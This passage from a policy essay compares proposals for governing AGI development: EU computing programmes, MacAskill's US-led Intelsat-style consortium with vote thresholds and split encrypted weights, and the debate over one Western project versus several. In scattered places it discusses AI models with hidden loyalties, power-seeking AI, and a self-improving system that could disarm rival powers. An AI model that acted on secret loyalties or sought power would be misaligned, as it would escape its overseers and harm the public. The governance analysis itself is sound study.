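| RAISE | AI tools, data and computing for scientists | €107 million at first | Companies and researchers |
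| European Future AI Lab | A joint laboratory for frontier models | Over €1 billion at first | Public and private partners |

The gigafactories are the largest of these. When the Commission opened the competition in July 2026, it offered up to €500 million each in EU money to as many as four smaller projects and up to €1 billion each to as many as three larger ones, with member states matching the EU money. The larger sites must eventually install at least four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful of Europe's existing publicly supported computing centres, which are called AI factories. Bidding closed on 12 November, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

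*EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that total funding for the gigafactories could exceed €30 billion. That is almost exactly what the think tank had requested for its laboratory, but two thirds of the gigafactory money would come from private investors, and separate consortia would run the sites. Eighteen of the EU's 27 countries agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, according to Prompt Media's *UE vrea să devină No. 1 mondial în IA* (2026). The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria were among those that did not. The plan would not create a council to decide what should be built with the computing time.

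The gigafactory plan has little central authority, so an abuse of power by the centre is unlikely. The plan also gives Europe little influence over how the most powerful models develop. A company that trains a model at a gigafactory must obey EU law on safety and data protection, but the countries that helped pay for the gigafactory have no vote on the model's release.

Its reliance on American chips could matter more. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and hopes to use European processors later. An American president who could make Anthropic cut off foreign users for 18 days could also hold up chip shipments. Washington might in practice have more power to stop a European project than any of the bodies Europeans have designed to oversee it.

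RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) comes closest to the original promise. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission invited companies and foundations to pledge help for researchers. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Mistral, a French company, will also work with CERN itself on a large AI model for physics. Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports initial funding of €107 million, rising to more than €3 billion a year by 2028, though the larger figure probably includes other EU research on AI.

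The Centre for Future Generations wanted RAISE to be a central hub with its own computing power and research teams working on trustworthy general-purpose models. The programme the Commission launched in Dublin looks more like the narrow academic plans the think tank had criticised. The programme may be good for science, but it will not produce a frontier competitor.

Under the more ambitious Grand Challenge, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, on 19 June 2026 to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. At least one private European company, Mistral, has probably matched the computing power in the award, although AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* suggests that none has. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's supercomputers in 2024. The award's 2.5 per cent share of that would be 800 chips, or about 3,200 even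 if the total has since quadrupled. AI Central itself reports that Mistral has 13,800 Nvidia chips tied to a loan for one new data centre near Paris.

AI Central argues more convincingly that public money spent on a private national champion can end up supporting a foreign owner, whereas investors cannot simply sell a public laboratory. Aleph Alpha, for years Germany's leading AI company, became part of the Canadian company Cohere in April 2026.

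In the newest plan, European governments and companies would run a joint laboratory. The European Future AI Lab would work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its first billion euros would cover roughly one frontier model at the prices that *Sovereign by necessity?* forecasts for late 2027, with little left for the next. But the laboratory could be a single body that owns a strong model, which the other programmes lack. Its founders will therefore have to answer the questions that *Building CERN for AI* tried to settle, including whether public representatives can outvote investors on releasing a model.

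### Middle powers outside Europe

Countries outside Europe could also form the core. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, co-wrote *Blueprint for multinational AI development*, the plan for countries trailing the United States and China to pool their pre-training. In 2023 he argued for a network of publicly funded laboratories in several countries, so that the failure or takeover of one would not be decisive. A network would be safer against a coup by a director or a host, but it would divide the chips among laboratories, a serious handicap for countries that are already behind.

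Some middle powers already share scientific programmes. Canada paid €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, and Britain takes part in EuroHPC. These are modest steps, since neither arrangement gives a partner control of anything dangerous.

For a middle power, the rules on access may matter as much as the votes. A country that uses the consortium's model through an online service can suddenly lose access if it falls out with the other members. Holding its own copy of the weights would remove that risk, but each extra copy is another target for thieves, and the country could use the model as it liked. The Centre for Future Generations plan leans towards security. Even full members would have access to sensitive work only under strict controls, and partial members would depend on services run by others.

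A consortium like this could still make power less concentrated worldwide. It would put more power in one European or middle-power institution, but it would give customers and governments an alternative to American and Chinese models. It would also risk becoming one more competitor in the race, under pressure to hurry its safety work.

### Objections to the laboratory

A safety centre that did not build the best models would have to learn about them from the companies that did. Chatham House expects those companies to guard their data and designs unless the law makes them share, and thinks good researchers may prefer to work where the strongest systems are. Moving safety researchers to a separate institution could also leave fewer of them close enough to notice trouble inside the companies.

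A law requiring companies to give the laboratory access would solve much of this problem. Aircraft makers already have to share safety information with regulators. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and a European law could only restrict their access to the European market. The laboratory could avoid depending on them by building its own frontier models, but that would cost far more and turn a safety centre into a competitor.

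Chatham House also doubts that a technical laboratory could deal with risks that appear only when people use AI, such as discrimination or job losses. The laboratory might also take too long to build. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build CERN's largest collider over about a decade. Engineers can expand data centres faster by adding chips in stages, so the delay is a weaker objection than the limits of technical research.

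Girish Sastry and co-authors warned more generally, in a 2024 paper on governing computing power, that a joint project could greatly expand the power of international bodies and that nobody had settled how its members would govern it. *Building CERN for AI* has since proposed a board, voting rules and a legal form, which partly addresses the governance question. How much power an international body would gain depends on the project. A shared data centre would add very little, while an exclusive AGI laboratory could give it more power than any such body has had before.

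### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some campaigners for AI safety think the whole idea is a distraction. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The main obstacle to safe AI is weak enforcement, which more research would not fix.
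2. Governments would most likely fund a new laboratory trying to catch up. It would be two or three generations behind, and its discoveries would not bind the companies in front.
3. Merging the leading companies and slowing them down together might make AI safer, but the companies would resist, and even Mistral would not want to disappear into a consortium.
4. Governments should therefore spend their limited time and political capital on a treaty.

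They add that a treaty can start before anyone has settled the technical details. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined every threshold, and governments spent several years tightening their agreement to protect the ozone layer.

This is a good argument against promoting a European competitor as a safety measure. Europe could still have other reasons to build one, such as keeping its hospitals and armies from depending on foreign models. An agency, like a ban without a laboratory, would also leave nobody with a model worth seizing.

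The Future of Life Institute's plan combines an inspection agency with a joint laboratory, each of which would give countries a reason to accept the other. The laboratory would train the frontier models, and the agency would supervise how the laboratory shared them. Only countries that accepted inspection could import large numbers of chips.

A laboratory that built no frontier models could also help inspectors, who need computers for testing advanced AI and staff who understand it. Centre for Future Generations researchers point out that Britain's AI Safety Institute hired technical experts quickly, while the EU's AI Office struggled to. A public laboratory that paid its staff well might train specialists for both bodies.

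Nuclear history gives some support to each side. The Baruch Plan relied on international ownership and failed, and the IAEA's inspections later became the main means of control. They worked for most countries but missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. The treaty that made the inspections nearly universal also promised members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a treaty on AI could similarly offer members access to a shared laboratory.

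## Intelsat for AGI: a US-led consortium with weighted votes

CERN can give every member one vote partly because no member could do much harm with a physics result. William MacAskill assumes that the United States would never accept equality in a project to build AGI. His plan, Intelsat for AGI, gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and lets its allies block only a few important decisions. It is named after Intelsat, an organisation in which the United States began with a larger majority and gave it up within nine years.

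### Who owned Intelsat

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives three main reasons for making the satellites an international project. Kennedy's government wanted a quick victory in the space race, where it was behind overall but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted to be the first to bring satellite links to developing countries, partly to keep them from turning communist. It also wanted to keep AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international telephone calls, from building a private system that mostly connected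 rich countries.

Congress passed a law in 1962 to create the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that would build the system with foreign partners. The company was formed on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Communications carriers and the public each held half its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

American negotiators kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for equal votes. The European governments bargained as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The resulting treaty took effect on 20 August 1964, and Britain published it as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

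Each country's government or telephone company paid a percentage of the cost, called its quota, and owned the same percentage of the satellites. The quota also determined its votes. According to the treaty's annex, Comsat, which signed for the United States, had 61.0 per cent (Forethought gives 60.1), Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Negotiators had based the quotas on forecasts of telephone traffic, including very long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American quota because calls between the mainland and Hawaii counted.

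The treaty had three voting rules:

- Ordinary matters needed a simple majority, so Comsat could decide them alone.
- On 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5 points. Comsat therefore needed some European support.
- If members could not agree within 60 days on the type of satellite, a budget, a contract or a launch for the first global system, the margin fell to 8.5 points.

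Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so with their help the United States could eventually override all of Europe. Nobody could override the United States. The members made most decisions unanimously, but the votes may still have mattered, because people bargain differently when they know who would win.

Comsat, the majority owner, also managed Intelsat. It drafted the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose the contractors, but needed the other members' approval for contracts worth more than $500,000. Companies competed for the work, and when two bids were equally good, Comsat was supposed to spread contracts among members in line with their quotas. Members could use inventions from the work without paying royalties.

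Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### How the American share shrank

The American share could fall as more countries joined, but not below about 50.6 per cent. Newcomers could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the original members' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so Comsat would always keep at least 83 per cent of its original 61 per cent.

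In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The 1964 treaty set a target date of 1 January 1970 but kept the interim terms in force until new ones replaced them. The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, which gave the Americans three extra years of the interim terms they had wanted to prolong.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) took management away from Comsat over a transition that ended in 1979. An Assembly gave each state one vote on general policy, while a Board of Governors ran the system. Governors' votes depended on how much their countries used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent, and any excess went in equal parts to the others. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

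1. At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it.
2. All but three of the governors supported it, whatever their votes.

With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could block a decision by the first route, but it needed at least three other governors to block one by the second. The other members could now overrule the United States, even though it had built the system.

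Intelsat's monopoly also depended on American power. In 1965 the US government prohibited American launches of rival communications satellites, and Western Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Regional satellite systems followed in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor ones as well. Rich members lost interest, the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

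### Why Forethought looks beyond CERN

Forethought presents Intelsat as an addition to the two usual models, CERN and the Manhattan Project, but does not claim that Intelsat is clearly better. Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, whereas CERN does pure science and the Manhattan Project built a weapon. Intelsat sold a service, paid its investors a return and hired private contractors, so it had rules for dividing profits and for giving the largest investor the largest say, which CERN has never needed.

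Intelsat also shows that a country with a large lead may choose to share control. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that their technology was not good enough. The United States shared control anyway, because it would have lost the propaganda victory if it had imposed a system on everyone.

This is weaker evidence for an AGI consortium than it first appears. The United States gave up little by sharing telephone satellites, partly because its armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications. If an AGI consortium let every member's army build its own AGI, it would lose the monopoly that is its main purpose. Nobody could have used Intelsat to overthrow a government, so its voting rules never had to stop a member from trying.

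The promise to renegotiate may be the hardest part to copy. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. A country with AGI might see its lead grow, and would then have little reason to give up votes. Forethought acknowledges this problem.

### MacAskill's consortium

MacAskill's plan, published in January 2026, has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. He leaves Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from, out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Both could buy shares, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei" and perhaps at a discount in return for its chip factories. Companies could invest for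 profit but would get no votes.

The consortium would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

Members would restrict large training runs elsewhere. The draft treaty attached to the plan sets the threshold at 10^27 arithmetic operations, 1,000 times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for their world monopoly in 2023. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about four months at full speed to reach it. Outsiders could exceed it with the consortium's approval, if they let the consortium verify that they were not training an AI to automate AI research. This restriction is narrower than a ban on all frontier models. A companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI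 Project Series* (2026), argues for limiting only the most dangerous abilities and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting, but leaves open whether this is technically feasible. Programming may be the hardest case, because companies will pay a great deal for AI that writes good software, and the same skill speeds up AI research.

Countries outside the consortium that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would receive cheap but restricted access to its models, part of its profits and the right to trade in AI products. They would also get a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members.

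The draft treaty also proposes limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave, including one meant to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. This responds to Hadshar and Davidson's fear of secret loyalties. But a rule against hidden loyalties does not help anyone find them, and the plan does not give the founders their own inspectors to look for them.

Two technical safeguards are supposed to protect the smaller founders if the United States seizes the data centres after AGI arrives. One is shut-off switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. Read literally, this gives New Zealand a veto over the whole project, far more power than its votes give it. The other encrypts the model weights and divides them among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. The comments on *Intelsat as a Model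 for International AGI Governance* present the same idea as a departure from Intelsat, which shared all its technical information with members.

MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders and a threshold of six, it would work like this:

1. A computer picks a random curve, described by a polynomial of degree five, and uses the point where it crosses the vertical axis as the decryption key.
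2. Each founder receives one other point on the curve.
3. Any six points determine the curve exactly, and therefore the key.
4. With only five points, every possible key remains equally likely, so five founders who conspire learn nothing.

The mathematics is sound, but it cannot protect a copy that someone has already decrypted to run the model. The scheme would also let any six of the other eight founders unlock the model without American consent, which is awkward for the United States. A variant could require the American piece plus any five others, which would give the United States a veto over unlocking the model without letting it act alone.

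### Counting the votes

The United States has 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders together have 15, countries in good standing receive 10, and later investors can buy the remaining 23 in stages. An ordinary decision needs more than half the votes, so the United States can decide it alone. MacAskill accepts this deliberately, since the plan's central idea is that other countries can get most of the benefits of an international project by influencing only a few decisions.

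Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes (66.7 per cent). They include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on its behaviour, deploying it and releasing its weights. The United States and all the other founders together have 67 per cent, which is barely enough. If the other founders split their 15 points equally, each has about 1.9, so one refusal would leave the group short unless non-founding members made up the difference.

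Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would need 14.7 of the 48 percentage points of the vote that it does not hold, or about 31 per cent of them. In 1964 it needed 12.5 of the other 39 points on important matters, or about 32 per cent. The two arrangements are therefore very similar, but MacAskill's has no counterpart to the 1971 rule that let other members overrule the United States. The other members would hold only 48 per cent of the vote, too little to pass anything.

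MacAskill says that companies' shares do not vote, but he does not say whether those shares still count towards the total. If they did not count and companies bought all 23 points, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. It would have the same power if companies bought 22 points, but not if they bought fewer. It could also have this power on the first day, before anyone had bought the shares, if unsold shares did not count.

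It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote. MacAskill's vote distribution includes their 10 points, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which they do not have. Even India, with less than a fifth of the world's population, would receive only about one per cent under his formula. These are the possible results:

| Shares that leave the count | Votes remaining | US share | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
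|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries in good standing (10) | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Company-owned or unsold shares (23) | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

If countries in good standing did not vote, companies would need to buy only 12 points to give the United States two-thirds.

The plan's main text fixes most of this problem by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need five of the other eight whatever its share of the votes. The draft treaty omits this rule, along with the shut-off switches and the divided weights. Under the draft, the United States could pass a major decision against all its founding partners with the support of countries that had bought 14.7 points. Oil-rich states could probably afford that many.

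The omission could also be permanent, because the draft lists amending the treaty as a major decision. Anyone with two-thirds of the votes could therefore remove whatever limits were left. Intelsat had a stricter rule in 1964. Changing the agreement that set members' quotas and payments required both a weighted vote and the approval of two-thirds of the members, counted individually.

MacAskill calls the treaty a plain English draft and says many of its details are probably wrong, so the missing rule may be an oversight. A government that signed would still have only the protections in the text.

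### Nine governments instead of one

MacAskill expects a coalition's members to demand safeguards against one another. He also argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

As an invented example of how strong this effect could be, suppose that each of nine leaders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to rule alone. A project under one of them has a 10 per cent chance of being led by a would-be dictator, but the chance that at least five of the nine are would-be dictators is less than one in a thousand.

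The real protection would be weaker. Authoritarian movements spread from country to country, so the chances are not independent. A would-be dictator could also win over other leaders with money or threats. Above all, the American president, rather than the median leader, decides ordinary matters in MacAskill's consortium, and is therefore far more important than the other eight leaders.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the stakes might be so high. The argument runs as follows:

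1. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the project's governing board is the most obvious choice.
2. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the project may soon have superintelligence far beyond anyone else's.
3. It might use that lead to automate the economy, build an army, disarm other powers or stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
4. At that point the board would in effect be a world government, and it would be up to the board whether to give any power back.

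The argument depends on the improvement being fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, and Forethought does not claim to know whether it would be. A private company would be the least likely to get that far, since its own government could take it over first. A coalition is harder for one person to capture from inside, but fewer outside powers could resist it, particularly if it included the whole chip industry.

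The same argument leads Forethought to prefer a coalition of democracies to a worldwide democracy. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Forethought adds that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while including everyone else would multiply it by only about another ten.

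That comparison supports a coalition over a dictator, but it barely addresses fairness. People outside the coalition want representation so that it cannot ignore their interests, not to add variety to its moral opinions. MacAskill concedes that his proposed membership is unjust to most of the world, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give other countries some control.

Forethought also wants each member's share of the votes to be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. It wants the first arrangement to be temporary, because governments will understand the problem better once they have AGI to help them. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years could be long enough for whoever controls AGI to make the renegotiation meaningless, and the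 draft has no provision for a missed deadline. When Intelsat's members missed theirs, the interim terms stayed in force, which benefited the largest member.

The single-country designs dealt badly with a president who wants to use a safe model against the opposition before an election. MacAskill's main plan improves on a project that answers only to him, because he could not approve a new deployment or rewrite the limits on the model's behaviour without the agreement of five other founders. But half the computers would be in his country, and the contractors would probably be American companies that had to obey his government's orders.

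If the president broke the rules, the partners' votes would not help them. Enforcing the consortium's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could use its 52 per cent of the votes to block any action against itself. The partners' only remaining protection inside the project would be the locks, which do not depend on the president's consent.

### MacAskill's later doubts

MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing many more chips, would be relatively muted. He also thinks it more likely that companies will make AI behave as intended because their customers want it to.

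Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. If progress is less explosive, the first developer is less likely to become a world government, and rivals have time to catch up. If commercial pressure solves the safety problem, the ability to pause for a few months matters less. The Hugging Face break-in came six months after he published these doubts, and it suggests he may have been too optimistic about commercial incentives.

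He still tentatively thinks the plan is desirable, but he published it unfinished and does not currently intend to continue that line of research.

### Whether the United States would sign

The plan would let the United States lead a monopoly on AGI while sharing the cost with other members. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, hundreds of times what *Sovereign by necessity?* forecasts for a model in late 2027. If he is right, sharing the cost would save the United States a huge amount. If countries in good standing received their 10 per cent free, the paying members would have to cover it, and the United States would pay about 58 per cent of the bill for 52 per cent of the equity.

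It would also gain a more secure supply of chips, and it would attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate theirs. Some of America's best researchers might be more willing to work for an international project than for a president they disliked.

Other countries could make threats as well as offers. MacAskill suggests they might withhold the machines that make advanced chips, ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. He compares the last threat to Airbus, which four European countries set up partly to avoid depending on an American aircraft monopoly. He also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He admits many of these steps look very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to gain complete control.

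The economic threats are the most credible, but they have limits. Refusing to sell new chipmaking machines would do little about the chips America already owned. Airbus needed decades to overtake Boeing, and a rival AGI project might have only a few years. Taiwan, whose factories the United States cannot currently replace, would have the strongest threat, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group. American allies also buy American-designed chips, so a trade fight would hurt both sides.

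MacAskill expects that if US leaders think AI is about as important as electricity or the internet, they will be drawn mainly by cost-sharing and see little reason to accept foreign vetoes. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will be willing to pay much more and will take foreign threats more seriously. He thinks an international project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur. But leaders who expected AGI to give them decisive power would also have the strongest reason to keep it for themselves.

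The Trump administration seemed reluctant to share in 2026. Its June export controls on two of Anthropic's models did not exempt the countries that MacAskill wants as founders. A later president might be more willing, particularly if training costs rose as fast as MacAskill expects.

The shut-off switches would probably be the hardest part to accept, and MacAskill writes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own if it thinks others have broken the agreement. The non-US founders could then destroy perhaps half of the computing power, but if the US government had the decrypted weights, it could keep running the model on the rest.

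Forethought warns that the United States could stop depending on its allies once it made enough advanced chips at home or owned enough of them to build AGI. The other eight countries would therefore have to insist on strong terms before the project began.

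## Several developers instead of one

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would create a monopoly on AGI partly to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Intelsat study with him, fears that merging the West's developers could make dictatorship more likely. She and Tom Davidson compared one project with several in *Should there be just one western AGI project* (December 2024, revised March 2025). By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they assume that nobody outside the United States and China is close to building AGI. They conclude, with many reservations, that a single project would probably be worse. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Bostrom have similar doubts for different reasons.

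### How a merger concentrates power

A merged project would have no rivals to expose its mistakes, less reason to share its best systems, and closer ties to the government. As a monopolist, it could sell an older model at a high price and use the newest one to extend its lead. Davidson and Hadshar think losing access to the best systems would weaken everyone else, because they expect advanced AI to greatly increase what people can do. Closer ties would also give the project government resources unrelated to AI.

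All of these changes would help someone planning a coup. The plotter would have far stronger AI than anyone else, and fewer independent institutions could resist. Davidson and Hadshar fear that even without a coup, a small group would settle how society uses AI before others could try different ideas.

They mention two possibilities that favour a single project. Fierce competition might give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty in a model. A merger might also slow the United States so much that China kept up, which would leave the world with two centres of power instead of one. They give the second possibility little weight because it depends on several uncertain steps.

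### Racing at home and with China

A single project would end the race between American companies, but the gain might be small. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulators could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

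The race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead has time to stop and test its systems when AI reaches human level, so moving faster early could allow more caution later, as Davidson and Hadshar point out. Pooling every company's chips might create such a lead. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

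The merged project might also be slow. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Xavier O'Rourke argued that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, training data, code and which ideas to pursue, and that a single project would probably make them less well than the best of several competing companies. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but said she might change her mind if the merged project had far more computing power.

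Some readers would welcome a slower project because it would leave more time for safety research. One gave the example of nuclear fusion, saying that progress slowed sharply after governments put most of their money into one type of reactor. Another replied that fusion probably had to wait for better magnets and electronics whatever governments did. One author answered that bureaucracy slows everything, including the work that makes AI safe, and that the people running a dangerous transition need to be competent. This is reasonable, but it assumes that they would use the extra speed for safety.

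### Whether one project would be easier to guard

Thieves can try to steal a company's model weights through its computer systems, its buildings or its staff. A merger leaves fewer systems to attack, but not necessarily fewer staff. In an example from the discussion, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, because a government that merges companies to beat China will probably also spend much more.

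A commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. If there are three projects, the spies divide their effort and have a 33 per cent chance against each, but their chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 70 per cent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance against each fell to about 21 per cent.

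The calculation assumes that a theft from any of the three projects would be equally harmful, which is true only if their models are about equally good. The commenter admitted that this is unrealistic, but noted that the projects would need to be about equal to balance each other's power, which is the main reason for wanting several. Projects equal enough to check each other would therefore each have a model worth stealing.

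One of the authors replied that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be, and expected that the government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. The government could also set strict rules and leave companies to pay for meeting them, since the profits from AGI would be large, although officials might find compliance hard to audit.

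Another commenter thought the paper made a single project look like a more tempting target for theft than it is, because it compared projects at the same date, when the merged one would have the better model. At the same level of capability, the commenter argued, the merged project would have better defences and its weights would be worth no more to a thief. The authors answered that if the United States put everything into one project, Chinese leaders would have more reason to think that AGI mattered above all else, and would try harder to steal it. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to do more to keep weights away from terrorists and small states than from China.

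### Dangerous draws and good examples

The paper did not discuss another argument for fewer projects, made by a commenter who compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous ones. The commenter thinks that destroying humanity is easier than defending it, so a dangerous AI could do more harm than a safe one built three months earlier could prevent. The commenter concludes that people should draw as few balls as possible, and use any safe AI they get to improve the odds before drawing again. For example, if each of five projects independently had a 5 per cent chance of building a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent.

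Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe. She worried more about a dangerous AI with no rivals than about one competing with powerful safe systems. Davidson added that one responsible company could change what all the others do. It could find and share a reliable way to make AI safe, show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or prove that a careful company can still make money.

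The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, but became somewhat more hopeful about experimental evidence. Davidson thought good examples would matter more than dangerous draws for the next few years, but that this "could easily reverse" once AI could design world-ending weapons. If he is right, the argument for several developers weakens as AI becomes more capable, and a policy that works well in 2026 might not work well for long.

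### What would change the verdict

Davidson and Hadshar call centralisation "probably net bad" and say that nobody should be very confident that it would be good. Their view depends partly on thinking that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI with aims of its own. Someone who puts that chance much higher would accept more concentration of power in exchange for fewer dangerous draws. They also list other findings that would weaken their case:

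- The government turns out to be able to secure one project but not several.
- Regulation fails to calm the race between American companies.
- China lacks the chips to speed up in response to a merger.
- Somebody designs a single project that would reliably sell advanced AI to outsiders and resist a coup.

They have not seen a convincing design of that kind, since a project that had become powerful enough might simply ignore its own rules.

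Davidson and Hadshar do not think a single project is inevitable. Others commonly argue that power will end up in one place anyway, so it would be better to build a good single project early. Davidson and Hadshar agree that an early, well-designed project would be better than a late, careless one, but rising costs will reduce the number of developers, not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two developers can split the revenue and both profit. A government that wants influence over AGI for military reasons can use contracts and partnerships, as it does with weapons makers.

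A harder worry to answer is that the first company to automate AI research will pull away from the rest. Advocates suggest outside oversight and rules requiring the company to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. The last rule would limit how far a leader could get ahead, but every sale would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. The rule would also need a regulator strong enough to impose it on the most powerful company in the world.

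Some readers cared less about the number of projects than about who would run a national one. One stopped weighing the advantages of centralisation after concluding that Trump would put someone in charge who did not understand the dangers. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect good and bad versions of either arrangement to differ more than the two arrangements do. But the same government would have to manage one project or regulate several, so a country that did one badly would probably do the other badly too.

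### One project for pre-training only

A comment under the paper develops the compromise that Davidson and Hadshar sketch, in which a central project would do only pre-training and safety testing. More than five private companies would adapt its models to particular uses, build products, sell access and test the products for ordinary faults. Only the central project could increase the compute used in pre-training, so Western developers would not race to build larger models. It could not sell to the public, run advertisements or lobby politicians, so it would find it harder to turn its technical lead into money and votes.

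The design only partly separates making the strongest models from deciding how everyone uses them, the two things that make a monopoly dangerous. The comment would still let the central organisation train its models further for its own work, including as agents that do AI research. The organisation would therefore keep the systems most able to produce a still stronger model, and those systems might matter more than any product the companies sold.

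The companies would also depend on a single supplier. If its managers gave one company a new model three months before the others, or withheld one from a company that had criticised them, they could decide which company won without selling anything themselves. An independent regulator might prevent this by publishing the terms of every licence and hearing complaints. The comment concludes that more work is needed to show whether anyone could limit the organisation in this way.

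### Power without pressure

Cotton-Barratt (2024) had already raised doubts about any single point of control in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*. The essay compares a lone AGI project to the ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner power over everyone and corrupts people who try to use it well. He published it on 13 September 2024, three months before the paper by Davidson and Hadshar, both of whom he thanks for their help. He chose to set out only the dangers of centralisation, and acknowledges that decentralised development might make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

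Cotton-Barratt's first objection is that even if the project used its power kindly, everyone else would live at its mercy, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. He says this resembles the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. He thinks a coalition of countries would be better than one company or state, but it would need its citizens' support, and he doubts that anyone could win that in time if AI improved very quickly.

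He also explains why power might corrupt people. Most people have both good and selfish motives, and society rewards good behaviour. Bad motives are hard to hide completely, so people often find it easier to improve their real ones. Somebody with enough power no longer needs rewards from others or fears their punishment. Subordinates also stop passing on bad news, and people who are willing to do wrong to get power are more likely to gain it. He thinks the same argument applies to organisations.

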